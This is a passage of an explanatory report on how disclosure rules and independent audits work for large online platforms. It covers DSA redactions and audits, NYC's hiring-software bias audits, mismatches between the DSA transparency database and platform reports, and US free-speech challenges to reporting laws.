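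Article 42(5) lets a company remove information from the public versions if publication might reveal its own or its users' confidential information, seriously weaken the security of its service, undermine public security or harm users. Regulators still receive the complete text, with a statement of reasons for the removals. The European Commission told the European Ombudsman that this statement must justify every redaction. The Commission then checks the public version against the legal limits and may treat an excessive redaction as a breach of the DSA. None of the three DSA fines so far concerned redactions.

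Some removals are easy to defend. Google replaced a page of general information with a note that it contained personal data, and X's *Independent Audit* (2024) omits the names of FTI's staff. But FTI also declined to attach the documents proving its expertise because they would become public, and invited interested parties to request them in writing. Withholding these documents did not protect any of X's company secrets. Readers learn that the team included former regulators and a machine-learning expert, but they can't verify this from the published report.

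The Commission published guidance on redactions and deadlines on 27 November 2024, the day X's first reports were due. It told companies to interpret the exceptions narrowly, but X had presumably already decided what to remove.

### The journalist and X's first risk report

X's first risk assessment was due by 28 August 2023, but the Commission received it on 14 September. Twelve days later a journalist requested a copy under the EU's general law on access to documents. The Commission refused in November, citing X's commercial interests. In June 2024 it refused again, adding that disclosure could harm the investigation it had since opened into X.

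The Commission relied on a "general presumption" that documents of this type should stay secret, without checking which passages of the report were sensitive. EU courts have accepted such a presumption for some other procedures, such as merger reviews. The journalist complained to the Ombudsman in September 2024. X published a redacted version that November, 14 months after the original request, and the journalist objected that "key parts" were missing.

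The European Ombudsman's *Recommendation on the European Commission's refusal to give public access* (2025) rejected the comparison between DSA risk reports and merger review files. Outsiders have no right to see merger files, but the DSA requires companies to publish their risk reports, even during an investigation. A report that a company must publish by law is unlikely to be entirely sensitive. The Ombudsman found maladministration and recommended that the Commission examine the report's contents and release as much as possible.

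The Commission also argued that public reactions to a risk report might interfere with the auditor's work. This argument is weak, because well-informed outside objections can show an auditor what to test. In 2024, for example, researchers could have told X's auditor about any risks the company had overlooked. The Commission's other argument, that companies might put less into their reports if they feared early disclosure, is more serious. But the Commission could have asked X which passages were confidential, as the Ombudsman suggested, and withheld only those.

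The Commission did not follow the recommendation. On 7 May 2026 the Ombudsman closed the case and confirmed the finding of maladministration, according to Pisonero Hernández in *European Ombudsman confirms maladministration by Commission*. The Ombudsman cannot force an institution to release a document, so after more than two and a half years the journalist still did not have the full report, despite the finding.

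The public also had to wait for the Commission's reasoning. The Commission fined X on 5 December 2025, but the decision first became public in late January 2026, when a committee of the US House of Representatives released it (Fabbri, *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced*, 2026). The Commission did not publish it until May (MLex, *X’s EU digital services law fine decision published*, 2026).

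### Auditors' conclusions beside the Commission's

| Service and duty | What the auditor concluded | What the Commission found | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, advertising repository | FTI (2024): positive with comments. BDO (2025): no opinion | Breach, part of a €120 million fine, December 2025 | FTI and the Commission disagreed |
| Temu, assessing the risk of illegal products | No published audit by December 2025 | Breach, €200 million fine, May 2026 | Impossible |
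| AliExpress, assessing and reducing the risk of illegal products | KPMG (2024): no opinion | Breach, €550 million fine, July 2026 | Impossible |
| Facebook and Instagram, assessing and reducing the risk of scam advertisements | EY (2024): no opinion on the risk duties | Preliminary breach, December 2026 | Impossible |
| Pornhub, protecting minors | FTI (2025): negative | Preliminary breach, March 2026 | They agree so far |
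| Stripchat, protecting minors | Positive (2025) | Preliminary breach, March 2026 | They disagree, though perhaps about different periods |

Half of these comparisons can't be made, and the rest are too few to show how often auditors are right. The selection is also skewed, because the Commission announces the breaches it finds but doesn't certify companies that comply. A list like this can therefore show where auditors were too lenient, but rarely where they were too strict.

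In the clearest case, FTI had passed X's advertising repository, and X relied on the audit in its defence. The European Commission's decision against X has a separate section on X's claim about the auditor's conclusions, but still finds a breach. X also objected that the Commission's reliance on risk assessment reports would create "adverse incentives". Companies that expect regulators to use frank reports against them have a reason to be less frank, although leaving out an obvious risk is itself a breach of the law.

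A Commission decision on X's duties to assess and reduce systemic risks, where FTI found failures, would be a better test of FTI's work. The Commission has been investigating X's compliance with these duties since December 2023. If it agrees with FTI, X will have received an accurate warning in August 2024 and declined to act on it.

### Temu and AliExpress

Temu's audit report was missing in early December 2025, but it was probably not yet due. The DSA's strictest duties began to apply to Temu around the end of September 2024. Its auditor had about a year from then to finish, and Temu had up to three more months to publish the report. XNXX's report was probably not due either, because the Commission designated XNXX after Temu. KPMG's count therefore doesn't show that either company was hiding anything. An audit finished in autumn 2025 also couldn't have influenced the Commission's preliminary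 findings against Temu, which date from July 2025.

The Commission built its case on other evidence. According to the European Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026), Temu's 2024 risk assessment relied on general information about online shopping instead of evidence about Temu itself. An independent testing organisation bought products from the site as an ordinary customer. A "very high percentage" of the chargers failed basic safety tests, and many baby toys contained too much of some chemical or had parts that could choke a child. Data from customs and market-surveillance authorities supported these findings. The announcement gives neither exact percentages nor sample sizes, so in this respect the public learned less about the Commission's tests than about EY's ten notices. The chargers also came from a selection of products, so readers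 can infer little from their failure rate about the share of unsafe goods on Temu as a whole. But the tests were strong evidence that Temu had underestimated the risk.

Anyone with the money to buy chargers, including an auditor, could have run such a test. An auditor who checked only whether Temu had a documented method for scoring risks would have missed the problem.

In the AliExpress case, much of the evidence was probably inside the company. CDE Almería's *La Comisión multa a AliExpress con 550 millones de euros*, a translated copy of the Commission's announcement, lists the failures. AliExpress had too few moderators for their workload. Shops stayed active after AliExpress penalised them for selling illegal products. Sellers avoided stricter checks by listing goods in the wrong category, and illegal products could stay online for weeks after AliExpress detected them. An auditor with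 the DSA's right of access could have compared the list of penalised shops with the list of active ones, or measured the time between detection and removal. But KPMG gave no opinion on the risk duties, and Albert attributes this to advice from KPMG's industry group on matters under investigation.

### Do audits lead to enforcement?

No audit can have prompted any of the three fines, because the Commission opened each investigation before the company's first audit was finished. It opened its investigations of X in December 2023, AliExpress in March 2024 and Temu in October 2024. Its investigation of Meta, opened in April 2024, also came before that company's first audit. Only later cases can show whether a critical audit ever leads the Commission to investigate a company it would otherwise have left alone.

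Audits might still have supplied evidence once the investigations had begun. The announcements on Temu and AliExpress list the companies' risk reports, their answers to formal questions, information from third parties and the Commission's own tests, but no audit. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) doesn't list an audit either, only public evidence, Meta's answers and complaints received by the Irish, Czech and Austrian regulators. But the lists for Temu and AliExpress are explicitly incomplete, and Fabbri notes that the Commission presumes the evidence it collects is not for disclosure. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the Commission used the audits.

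The companies' own risk reports clearly mattered. The Commission saw that the risk of scam advertisements had stayed largely unchanged across Meta's first four yearly reports for Facebook and Instagram, and took this as a sign that Meta had failed to learn from experience. An auditor can notice the same thing by comparing several years of reports, without any special access.

Enforcement also leads to more audits. Temu and AliExpress, like X, had to submit action plans that include an independent audit, Temu by 28 August 2026 and AliExpress by 20 October. The European Board for Digital Services then has a month to give its opinion, and the Commission has another month to decide. These audits should be easier to judge than the yearly ones, because the auditor can compare specific promises with what the company did.

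A settlement can bring closer supervision still. In June 2025, AliExpress made binding commitments on matters such as its system for reporting illegal products and the transparency of its advertising. The later fine did not cover these matters. According to the European Commission's *Commission makes AliExpress commitments under Digital Services Act binding*, a monitoring trustee reports directly to the Commission on how AliExpress keeps its commitments and whenever the trustee notices an anomaly. The yearly auditor can also use the company's monitoring records. Nobody has a comparable duty to check Google's promises about YouTube's terms of use between yearly audits.

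### When the company decides whether the rule applies

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires some employers to publish audit results, but nobody knows which employers have to. An employer that uses certain software to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, publish a summary of the results on its website, and tell candidates that it uses the software.

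The central figure in the summary is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If the software selects 50 of 200 men and 30 of 200 women, the rates are 25% and 15%, and the impact ratio for women is 0.15/0.25, or 0.6. Auditors calculate the ratios by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The law sets no minimum, so an employer with a ratio of 0.6 may keep using the software if it publishes the number, though other laws against discrimination still apply.

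For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had student investigators search the websites of 391 employers much as a job applicant would. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (under 5%), along with 13 notices to candidates. The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some probably used no such software, others may have used it but decided that the law didn't cover them, and a few may have published a summary that the students couldn't find. An outsider who doesn't know how an employer uses its software can't tell compliance from a violation, which is the problem the title refers to.

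Under the city's definition, the rules cover software that produces a score, ranking or similar output only if the employer relies on that output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. An employer whose recruiters see a ranking and then "consider the whole application" can decide that the rules don't apply, even if the recruiters nearly always pick from the top of the list, and it doesn't have to tell anyone about that decision.

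Employers also have a financial incentive not to publish their audit results. The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one. These penalties can add up over many days, but publishing a poor impact ratio gives rejected applicants evidence for a discrimination lawsuit, which could cost the employer far more.

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025. The responsible city department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in about two years, which is unsurprising because applicants can't complain about software they don't know exists. Three-quarters of the state auditors' test calls to the city's helpline about the subject never reached the right department. The department had also checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state auditors found at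 least 17 potential violations among the same companies.

The DSA avoids the worst of this problem because the Commission decides which services it covers and publishes the list. Anyone can check that list against the 25 expected audit reports and see which are missing, which is how KPMG could name Temu and XNXX. But companies still initially decide what belongs to a listed service, and X used that freedom to leave Grok out of its risk reports.

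New York could remove much of the uncertainty by requiring every large employer to file a short statement on whether it uses software to screen candidates and, if it considers itself exempt, why. Investigators could check a random sample of the exemptions, and failing to file would itself be a violation that anyone could see.

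## How are disclosure rules written, and are the published figures reliable?

Two companies can follow the same disclosure rule and publish figures that can't be compared, even when it is clear which companies the rule covers. The EU has tried to prevent this in content moderation with two instruments that cover the same decisions, one in totals and the other case by case.

The totals appear in transparency reports, which designated services publish twice a year and most smaller platforms publish once a year. The individual decisions go into the Transparency Database, a public website that the Commission opened in September 2023. When a platform restricts a user's post or account, it must send the user an explanation, called a "statement of reasons", and must also file it in the database "without undue delay", leaving out personal data. The eight largest social networks filed about 630 million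 statements in the second half of 2025. The statements don't include the posts, so a reader can see that TikTok removed a video for violence but can't check whether the video was violent.

### The common templates

Until 2025, each company designed its own report. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) introduced common templates for data collected from 1 July 2025. Designated services report on January to June and July to December, and must publish within two months of the end of each period. They must keep each report online for five years and clearly mark any corrected version. The first reports using the templates were due at the end of February 2026, according to Creatives Unite's *Tech Giants File Transparency Reports Under New DSA Rules* (2026).

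The spreadsheets cover orders from authorities, users' notices, measures the platform took on its own initiative, complaints, automated moderation, the number of moderators and monthly users in each country. The Commission applied the same categories to the database from the same date so anyone could check one against the other.

The most informative figure, found in the written part, is a measure of how much forbidden content users saw, such as its share of all views. Companies must provide this and, where applicable, estimate how many people the content reached before the platform acted. But both go in a text field of at most 5,000 characters with no set formula, so each company can calculate them differently.

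### What a drafter has to choose

| Choice | A real rule | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Intended reader | A DSA statement of reasons is written for the user whose post the platform restricted | Other readers don't have the post, so they can't judge the decision |
| Unit counted | EU platforms count notices and the items named in them separately | Platforms must keep two counts, and readers can confuse them |
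| Common definitions | The EU templates have 15 main categories of violation | Platforms have to fit their own rules into someone else's headings |
| Language and country | The largest platforms must report the accuracy of their software in each of 24 languages | Platforms must identify languages, and small ones yield few cases |
| Frequency | Statements go to the database without undue delay, reports come out twice a year | Fast filing leaves little time to catch errors, while reports can describe events eight months old |
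| Machine-readable form | EU reports must be in CSV, a plain spreadsheet format | Complicated cases don't fit the columns |
| Outside checking | DSA auditors examine the reporting duties every year | The check usually comes after publication |
| Penalty for error | New York can fine social networks up to $15,000 per violation per day over their moderation reports | Companies may disclose only what their lawyers can defend |

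Details in the instructions can change a figure greatly. If one notice names ten posts and another names one, the platform reports two notices and eleven items. If two people report the same video, that also counts as two notices. A platform that switched from counting notices to counting items could seem to have five times as much work.

The rule on response times is more troubling because it lets platforms leave out rejected notices when they report their median time to act. Suppose a platform removes 40 reported posts within two hours and takes three weeks to reject 60 other reports. It can publish a median of two hours or less, although most people waited three weeks for an answer.

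Platforms also apply the same categories differently. The templates separate illegal posts from posts that break a platform's own rules, but many posts do both. LinkedIn and Pinterest count such posts only under their own rules, and X states in its report that it takes no measures on its own initiative on the basis of illegality. A zero in the column for illegal content may therefore reflect how a platform classifies posts more than an absence of illegal posts.

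### Do the two sets of figures agree?

Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) made the most thorough comparison so far in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*. They collected all 630 million statements that the eight networks filed for July to December 2025, along with the spreadsheets from the same companies' first harmonised reports. They compared the number of actions in each, the use of automation and the speed of filing, and checked whether the user numbers were plausible.

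| | Own-initiative actions under the platform's rules: database | Report | Actions after ordinary notices: database | Report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.9 million | 171.8 million | 186,213 | 155,213 |
| Instagram | 53.1 million | 55.9 million | 81,599 | 89,275 |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.0 million | 24,570 | 484 |
| Pinterest | 168.6 million | 184.3 million | 335 | 1,362 |
| Snapchat | 0.69 million | 19.8 million | 1,755,538 | 2,961 |
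| TikTok | 169.2 million | 258.7 million | 59,412 | 95,993 |
| X | None | 20.9 million | None | 388,095 |
| YouTube, without advertisements | 0.17 million | 30.0 million | 210,933 | 418,761 |

Facebook's and Instagram's counts of own-initiative actions differ by less than 10% between their reports and the database, and YouTube's counts for advertisements differ by less than 2%. But YouTube reported nearly 180 times as many actions on users' content as it filed in the database. Snapchat reported 29 times as many own-initiative actions as it filed in the database, but filed almost 600 times as many notice-based actions as it reported.

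The law explains some of the gap. Platforms don't have to issue a statement of reasons for "deceptive high-volume commercial content", which is mostly spam, or when they have no contact details for the user. A network that deletes millions of spam comments could therefore correctly report far more actions than it files statements for. These exemptions can't explain why the database has more notice-based actions for Snapchat than Snapchat's own report does. Part of the gap at X may also be a labelling problem, since X filed about 220,000 statements that followed notices but didn't specify the kind of notice.

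X's statements are hard to believe for other reasons. Almost all of them describe the restricted content as "synthetic media", meaning AI-generated or manipulated material, and only a few dozen describe it as text, even though X is mainly a text-based network. TikTok never used the synthetic-media label in its statements, although it reports labelling tens of millions of AI-generated videos a year. Using the database to compare AI-made content on the two platforms would therefore give a meaningless result.

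X filed almost nothing for the first 56 days, and its median filing delay over the half-year was 31 days. TikTok's was nearly 18 days, while LinkedIn and Snapchat usually filed on the same day. YouTube's report gave 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, a country of 18 million people. Google said that limits on tracking people across devices might have caused overcounting, but Trujillo and colleagues point out that the figure covers signed-in users. User numbers matter because the Commission uses them to designate services.

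The team also scored each platform's reporting from 1 to 5. X got 1.0 for the database and 4.7, a joint top score, for its report, which suggests that separate teams at X prepare the two. The scores need some caution, because Snapchat's report got full marks for consistency, a criterion that includes agreement between the database and the report, despite the 600-fold difference.

Many of these problems predate the common templates. Urman and Makhortykh (2023) compared companies' reports with the Santa Clara Principles, a set of civil-society transparency standards, and found large differences in what they disclosed. Kaushal and colleagues (2024) examined 131 million statements from November 2023, and Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2025) examined 353 million from the database's first 100 days. Both studies found vague categories and contradictions about automation. Facebook and Instagram, for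 example, reported extensive fully automated moderation but did not label the decisions in their statements as fully automated, and still did not in late 2025.

A large disagreement between the two instruments shows that at least one figure is wrong or that they don't measure the same thing. Agreement doesn't prove that either is right, because a company could fill both from the same faulty log.

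On 2 December 2026, the Commission discussed the problem with the largest services and national regulators. According to the European Commission's *Workshop on transparency obligations for content moderation under the Digital Services Act*, they covered the format of the reports, the use of category labels, data quality and inconsistencies between the two instruments. The companies said they were committed to publishing the most accurate data possible. The Commission's account names no platform and gives no deadline for corrections.

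Trujillo and colleagues recommend clearer definitions, permission to add data that don't fit the templates, and an automatic check of every report before publication. Such a check would have caught that YouTube entered only a link to a PDF where its user numbers should have been. But it could not have shown which of Snapchat's totals was correct, because verifying them requires Snapchat's own records.

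### One system, several error rates

Companies can also choose the denominator for their error rates. In an invented example, a platform's software checks 1,000,000 posts in a month and removes 10,000, of which 1,000 broke no rule. It also misses 2,000 posts that broke the rules. Users appeal 500 removals, and the platform reverses 200.

| What the platform could call its error rate | Calculation | Result |
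|---|---|---|
| Reversals as a share of all posts checked | 200/1,000,000 | 0.02% |
| Reversals as a share of removals | 200/10,000 | 2% |
| Reversals as a share of appeals | 200/500 | 40% |
| Mistakes in a random sample of removals | 40/400 | 10% |
| Mistakes in a random sample of all posts checked | 30/10,000 | 0.3% |

All five figures describe the same software, but only the random sample of removals estimates how often a removal is wrong. The 2% rate is too low because most people never appeal. The company could lower it further by hiding the appeal button. If only 100 people then appealed and 40 won, the rate would fall to 0.4%.

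The EU templates require figures for accuracy, precision and recall. Accuracy is the share of all decisions that were correct, including decisions to leave a post up. It tends to look excellent because most posts are harmless. In the invented example, software that removed nothing would be 98.9% accurate.

The instructions call for these figures "for automatically removed content", but recall can't be calculated from those removals alone because it also depends on the posts the software missed. Each company therefore has to decide which posts to measure.

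The published figures give a rough estimate of the share of rule-breaking items the companies chose for their test sets. If A is accuracy, P precision and R recall, that share is (1 − A) / [(1 − R) + R(1 − P)/P]. The top of the fraction is the share of decisions that were wrong, and the bottom is the number of mistakes per rule-breaking item. The last column below applies this formula to the figures that Trujillo and colleagues collected.

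| | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of rule-breaking items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | 1% or less |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | Under 2% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | About 7% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | About 74% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | Impossible |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | About 96% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | About 75% |
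| YouTube, users' content | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | About 1% |
| YouTube, advertisements | 97.7% | 96.3% | Almost 100% | About 59% |

It is very unlikely that three-quarters of all posts on X break its rules, so X probably measured its software on a narrower set, such as posts it had already flagged, where high recall is easy to achieve. Facebook's figures are consistent with a set in which almost everything was harmless. The company's 52% recall may therefore reflect a harder test rather than worse software, and ranking the two companies by recall would be a mistake.

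Snapchat's published accuracy is too low to describe the same decisions as its precision and recall, which would require an accuracy of at least about 89%. Snapchat may have averaged the results of several classifiers. If other companies did the same, the shares implied by their figures are less reliable. YouTube's accuracy on users' content is almost exactly what it would have been if its software had removed nothing. Taken literally, YouTube's recall means that the software caught about one in 670 rule-breaking items, so YouTube may have meant something else by "recall".

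The breakdown by language is no better. Facebook and Instagram reported accuracy for all 24 official EU languages, but X did so for only seven. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported accuracy by country instead, and Pinterest gave no breakdown. Snapchat explained that it doesn't generally track the language of posts. In a country like Belgium, which has three official languages, a national figure doesn't show how accuracy differs between them.

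### What auditors check in the reports

DSA auditors check whether a company published its reports on time, included the required figures and filed its statements of reasons. KPMG found that negative conclusions fell between the first and second rounds of audits, from about 31% to 22% for the basic reporting duty and from 26% to 14% for the duty to file statements in the database. Auditors found missing categories, undocumented calculations, duplicate statements and statements that never reached the database. Some companies had monitored only part of the process that sends statements to the database.

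Auditors have sometimes passed companies whose published figures were wrong. KPMG lists mismatches between companies' internal data and their published reports among the reasons for "positive with comments" conclusions, which count as passes. The auditors may have passed these companies because the differences were below their materiality thresholds.

In the second round of audits, neither X nor Snapchat received a negative conclusion on any obligation. In the following months, X filed no statements on the 20.9 million own-initiative actions in its report, and Snapchat's two counts of notice-based actions differed almost 600-fold. The audits covered an earlier period, so these discrepancies don't prove that the auditors missed the same errors. But according to Trujillo and colleagues, X has filed statements only about illegal content since the database opened, including the months that BDO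 audited.

The third audit round is the first that can cover the harmonised reports. An auditor could draw 300 decisions at random from a platform's internal log and look for each one in the database. If all 300 were there, the auditor could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the logged decisions were missing. Tracing 300 statements from the database back to the log would reveal duplicates and wrong labels. Outsiders can't do either check, because the public statements don't identify the posts.

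### Free speech and disclosure in the United States

American lawmakers have less freedom to require such reports, because the First Amendment also protects people and companies from having to speak. California's AB 587, signed in 2022, required large social networks to report to the state twice a year. Companies had to state whether and how they defined hate speech, extremism, harassment, disinformation and foreign political interference, describe their policies on each, and count the posts they had flagged and acted on.

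X sued to block the law, but the trial court refused because it found the requirements reasonably related to the state's interest in transparency, according to California Insider's *Judge Hands Elon Musk’s X a Win in Lawsuit*. Courts use this lenient test when a business has to disclose factual, uncontroversial information about what it sells, such as when a restaurant has to post its hygiene rating.

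In September 2024 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, reversed that decision. Smith (2024), in *X Corp. v. Bonta*, wrote for the court that the reporting provisions probably violated the First Amendment. The argument has three steps:

1. A company that explains what it counts as hate speech or disinformation gives an opinion on a disputed political question. Putting the opinion in a moderation policy doesn't turn it into commercial speech.
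2. The state therefore had to pass strict scrutiny, the most demanding constitutional test, under which a law must serve a compelling interest and restrict speech no more than necessary.
3. The law went further than necessary. A company could, for example, disclose whether it moderates a category of speech without having to define the category.

The Ninth Circuit called the beliefs at issue "sensitive, constitutionally protected speech" (Goldman, 2024, *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Much of California’s Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law (AB 587)*). California later settled and accepted a permanent ban on enforcing AB 587's reporting provisions, according to Justia's *X Alleges New York’s “Stop Hiding Hate” Act Impinges Free Speech*.

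New York passed a similar law, the Stop Hiding Hate Act, which took effect in June 2025. X sued again, calling the law's reporting provisions a "carbon copy" of California's, and the sponsors, Brad Hoylman-Sigal and Grace Lee, replied that X was using the First Amendment as a shield against accountability (Fortune, 2025).

On 26 August 2026, John Cronan, a federal judge in Manhattan, dismissed X's suit against New York's law (Stempel, 2026, for Reuters). X had argued that the law exposed it to lawsuits and large fines unless it disclosed "highly sensitive and controversial speech". Cronan considered the required information "purely factual and uncontroversial" and reasonably related to New York's interest in letting people make informed choices about social media, according to The Jerusalem Post. The Ninth Circuit had rejected essentially the same reasoning for California's law.

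Supporters can point out that neither law tells a platform what to remove. A company may have any policy on hate speech, or none, and users who know the policy can choose another network. Opponents answer that disclosure can pressure companies, since an official who dislikes a company's policy on election fraud can search its report for errors and sue. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press supported X in the California case because it feared that a ruling for the state would also endanger the editorial independence of news organisations.

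The opponents' argument is strongest for definitions and weakest for plain totals. The number of posts a platform removed last month is a fact, but a count of "disinformation" is less neutral because someone first has to decide what belongs in it. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by letting each company report under its own headings, but readers would then lose the comparability that the EU designed its common categories to provide. The EU's list includes misinformation and foreign interference, which closely resemble subjects in the California law.

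Cronan's ruling doesn't bind other courts, and any appeal would go to the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York. That court has already considered an older New York law, blocked by a trial judge, which requires networks to have a policy on hateful conduct and a way for users to report it. In *Volokh v. James* (2025), the Second Circuit asked New York's highest court what the law requires. The state court answered in June 2026 that a network doesn't have to respond to a user's report (summarised in Freeman, 2026, *PLAINTIFF SOCIAL MEDIA PLATFORMS BROUGHT SUIT IN FEDERAL COURT*). This narrow reading makes the law easier to defend, but it also gives users less. If the Second Circuit upheld the Stop Hiding Hate Act, two appeals courts would disagree about very similar laws, and the Supreme Court would be more likely to take up the question.
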